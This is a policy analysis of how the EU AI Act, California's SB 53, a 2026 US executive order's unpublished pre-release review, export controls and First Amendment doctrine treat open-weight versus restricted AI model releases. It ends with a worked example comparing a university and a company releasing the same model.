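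The guidelines deny this relief to a developer that charges for the model, limits it to research or excludes some users. A laboratory that gives weights only to vetted biologists therefore has more paperwork than one that posts the same weights publicly, unless the research exemption applies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that policymakers wrongly treat AI as either open or closed, an assumption they inherited from open-source software. The Act's relief has this fault because it gives developers no credit for choosing tiered access.

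Researchers who adapt someone else's model are better protected. Under the guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

### Models with systemic risk

The open-source relief does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

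A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to count as a model with systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if it is dangerous enough. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

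A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories assess nearly the same four areas of risk that DeepSeek later adopted, and agree not to release a model unless they judge the risks acceptable. They send a full report to the Commission's AI Office. They also publish a summary if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks, but can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

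Two parts of the Code directly affect open research. Signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's policy for reporting flaws, a protection that AI developers had rarely offered. The Code also waives its security requirements for any model less capable than one already available to download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the baseline rises whenever somebody releases a stronger one for download, as it does in DeepSeek's policy.

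The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine seems to have been announced in the first four months of enforcement. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

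The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is effective for hosted models, but the Act can prevent harm from open-weight models only through the assessment before release, which the developer carries out itself.

### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

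| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions | Every covered developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every covered developer |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers |
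| Add a summary of the risk assessment and of any outside evaluators' role to each model report | Large developers |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information a model provides if people can find it elsewhere in much the same form. The law therefore considers marginal risk for information, but not for what a model can do.

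The law allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, whether the reason is commercial or to prevent harm, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full version for five years. No outsider routinely checks the justification, although the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

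This redaction rule would probably not have settled the dispute over METR's report, because the law covers only documents that developers must publish themselves. Legislators could extend the rule to outside evaluations of the same models.

SB 53 does not stop anyone from publishing a model, and it is more favorable to tiered access than the EU's open-source relief. Under the California law, giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let researchers test a model before having to publish the model report.

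### Washington's unpublished review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do in an attack. The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary review with four steps:

1. The National Security Agency sets a threshold for "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
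2. A developer asks the government whether its model is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who will get early access.

The order counts the 30 days before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. Press reports often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release.

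The order has two sensible features. It covers models based on a dangerous ability instead of the number of training operations, so a small model that is very good at hacking could qualify. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few such organisations were among Anthropic's first partners.

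Agencies finished the AI model evaluation framework around 1 August, but three people told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

### The records request

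The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

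The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them redacted. They confirmed the involvement of two senior technology officials and little else. On 30 October the government identified another 30 records and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that it gave to Protect Democracy:

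| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming partners cleared for early access | 46 | National security, the information-sharing law, and commercial confidentiality |

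The messages listed in the index date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials had begun clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. When Protect Democracy asked for records on the legal authority for the review, the government pointed to the draft order.

If the test questions were public, a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which abilities matter. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or how a developer can challenge the result. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise in which the tests stay classified but officials publish a regularly updated threshold of computing power or capability. A university team could then check, without first approaching the government, whether its model might be covered.

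### Is the review really voluntary?

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department required a licence for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, after the government reportedly gave approval.

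Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing, because no developer could treat a government request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since a staged launch also gave it time to test its safeguards. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the restriction "bad news", which suggests that the company would not have chosen it.

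Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to doing it without published rules, because an administration could then favour a company or political party. He wants Congress to create a temporary power, subject to disclosure, court review and congressional override.

### The reported exemption for open weights

The framework is secret, so reports of how it treats open models rely on unnamed sources, and the reports differ. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the review would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported more narrowly that nothing in the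 framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

If the framework only protects models already released, officials could still ask to test an open model before its release. Exempting open models altogether would be the reverse of proportional disclosure, because the government would review hosted models, which a developer can withdraw at any time, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw.

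The practical argument for exempting open models is that they were still weaker than the best closed ones, so they added less risk. The review also depends on cooperation, and Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models are largely Chinese. An American review of open models would therefore have missed many of the strongest, while giving their American competitors extra work.

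### Why export controls miss published weights

US export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send controlled technology abroad, or to show it to a foreign national inside the United States. But the Export Administration Regulations generally exclude technology and software already published, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, provided they have not accepted limits on publication. NSDD-189 applies a similar principle to federally funded work.

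Like the EU's relief, these exclusions favour complete openness. A university that sends weights in confidence to ten vetted researchers abroad has exported them, but posting the same file for everyone counts as publication. Few academic models are under controls strict enough for this to matter today. If the controls tightened, a team that restricted access as a precaution would need legal advice that it could avoid by posting the weights publicly.

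In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export to many countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* describes. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, because anyone could already get the more powerful open one. The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

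The June 2026 order applied only to Anthropic. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order required a licence before any foreign person could use the two models, inside or outside the country. It treated access to a hosted model as an export, even though users received only the model's answers. The government therefore placed tighter controls on two models that Anthropic could monitor than on any model that people can download.

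Export controls can do little about weights after publication. An order can make a company take the file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can repost it on a server abroad. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right points. The most obvious one is before release, while the developer holds the only copies.

The government can also act against companies that host or buy a foreign model. According to Axios, officials have considered making US companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, and cutting off Chinese developers through the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. These measures would reduce ordinary business use but would have little effect on criminals who have already downloaded a copy. The measures would also face legal limits, because Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic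 powers to restrict trade in informational materials. In 2020, judges relied partly on that rule to block restrictions on TikTok.

### The free speech argument against a licence

A law requiring permission before anyone published powerful weights would avoid the problem of recall. Just Security notes that the president could not create such a requirement alone, because it would need a basis in an existing statute or a new one. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A developer who challenged a licence under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would probably argue as follows:

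1. Publishing a model's weights is speech.
2. A rule that forbids publication until an official approves it is a prior restraint, a form of censorship that courts presume to be unconstitutional.
3. The government can justify a prior restraint only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
4. The government cannot show this for the model in question.
5. The licence requirement is therefore unconstitutional.

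Nobody knows whether courts would accept that weights are speech. The closest precedents concern source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his code was speech because programmers use code to express ideas to each other. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in 2001, but allowed the government more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

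Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because nobody writes them and a programmer cannot read an idea in a list of several billion numbers. But researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and a file can carry information even if people need software to interpret it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled.

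Arguments about what AI systems write also do not settle whether publishing a model is protected speech. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI speech is speech, not conduct. A court could accept this for a chatbot's answers and still treat the file that produces them as a machine. But Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds that almost every justice in the NetChoice cases doubted whether using AI tools counts as protected speech. Those cases concerned how social media companies choose what to show, so they are only weak evidence about publishing a model.

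A paper is clearly speech, source code probably is, and model weights may not be. A licensing requirement that covered only weights would therefore have the best chance of surviving a court challenge. It would also do the least damage to science, because researchers could still publish their findings and methods.

A rule is a *prior restraint* if it restricts publication in advance, as a licence requirement does. Courts are less strict about penalties for harm that a release has caused, because these apply after publication. A duty to publish safety documents, as in SB 53, doesn't restrict publication, but companies can object that it forces them to speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court accepted that objection to part of a California law requiring reports from social media companies.

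An informal request can also be a prior restraint. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles. The commission could not ban a book, but it mentioned possible prosecution in its notices, and police officers followed up on them. If Conner is right about the pressure on developers, the federal review is vulnerable under this precedent even though it is labeled voluntary. A developer would still have to sue, and one that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to.

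The requirement to show *direct, immediate and irreparable harm* comes from a justice's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government has rarely met such a standard. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case when another publication printed similar information. An AI case could end the same way, because a government lawyer would struggle to show that a release will cause irreparable harm if an equally capable model is already free to download.

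If a court decided that the licence regulated what weights do rather than any idea they express, it would probably use a test that is easier for the government to meet. The government would need an important purpose and a rule that did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The second requirement is close to the necessity step in the EU's proportionality test. A ban on one model with a proven ability to help make a biological weapon might pass, but a ban on every model above a computing threshold would be much harder to justify.

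### Safeguards that might save a licence

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whatever the courts decide about speech. The main protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, a court must review the decision promptly, and the government must bear the burden of going to court and proving its case. Later rulings also require clear standards, so that officials cannot approve or refuse as they please. The table shows how a licence for weights might meet these conditions and how the current federal review compares.

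| Safeguard | A licence for weights | The federal review in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | A public threshold, with only the test questions classified | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
| A short, fixed period | The developer may publish if officials have not decided within 30 days | Up to 30 days before release to partners; no published limit on the wait after that |
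| Prompt review by a court | A judge examines classified evidence in private | The order creates no right that a developer can enforce in court |
| Burden on the government | Officials must show what the release would add to existing models | No published rule, since the review is officially voluntary |

The federal review would fare badly if judged as a licence, though its designers can answer that it isn't one. The middle column also shows the drawbacks of the safeguards. Thirty days may be too short to test a model thoroughly, especially if officials have to try the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. A longer period would allow more testing but make the licence easier to challenge.

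### The July letter and the case for limits

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Eight days later, technology companies asked the US government to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) counted more than 25 companies among the first signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

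EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports the letter's argument that organisations can adapt an open model instead of training their own or paying for the most expensive one, control their data, and choose where the model runs. The letter gave no measured savings. The signatories acknowledged that a developer has limited oversight once it has released the weights, and that altered versions can be hard to identify.

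The signatories had commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed only after critics noticed their absence. Anthropic, which did not sign, has never released open weights and earns money from hosted access, so its caution also suits its business. Masnick accused the company of claiming to oppose a ban while supporting rules that would remove what makes open models useful.

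The case for limits rests on how fast open models improve. Lawfare cites AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, and predicts that they will soon be capable of the kind of attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face. On that estimate, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in July 2026 would become available in a free download between November and February, and Congress rarely passes a law that quickly.

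People also disagreed about how close open-weight models already were to closed ones. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* described a Chinese model released that month as matching the top American systems, but Moonshot itself conceded that its Kimi K3 had not matched the best closed models overall.

The letter's objection to broad limits is convincing, because most open models add little risk and a limit on American developers would leave Kimi K3 and its successors available. Its objection to premature limits is weaker. A limit on weights works only if it comes before release, and a government that waits for proof of harm will be unable to withdraw the model that caused it. A narrow duty to test the most capable open models before release would address both concerns, though it would bind only developers within its jurisdiction.

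In December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries.

### One model, two developers

Suppose a university and a large American company each release the same open-weight language model. It has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing involved is:

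Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 63 times the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model, but below its threshold for systemic risk and far below California's threshold. Both developers offer the weights free, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them.

| Rules | University | Large company |
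|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no duties, if the release is for research and not commercial; otherwise the same as the company's | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| SB 53 | None | None |
| Federal review | None if the reported exemption is right; otherwise voluntary | The same, but with more pressure to cooperate if it has other business with the government |
| Export controls | Generally none once the weights are public | The same |

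Neither developer needs permission to release the model. The company's extra work in Europe would not delay the release by much. Neither duty concerns how dangerous the model is.

If each developer used five times as much computing, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would lose its open-source relief in Europe and have to assess the model for systemic risk, test it and report serious incidents. The university could still argue that its release is not commercial, so the same weights could reach the public without any of those checks. California's law would still apply to neither developer.

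If training used 20 times the original computing, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would also apply. The company would have to publish its risk framework and a summary of its assessment. The university might have to do the same, because the law defines large developers by revenue, and a university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. Few universities could afford to train such a model, however.

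The original, smaller model could still be the most dangerous of the three if its developer had trained it specifically for hacking. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's computing threshold would cover it. The Commission could designate it as a systemic risk, but would first have to find out what it could do. The NSA's classified tests are designed to detect hacking ability, but if reports of an exemption are correct, the agency would not run them on a model with open weights.
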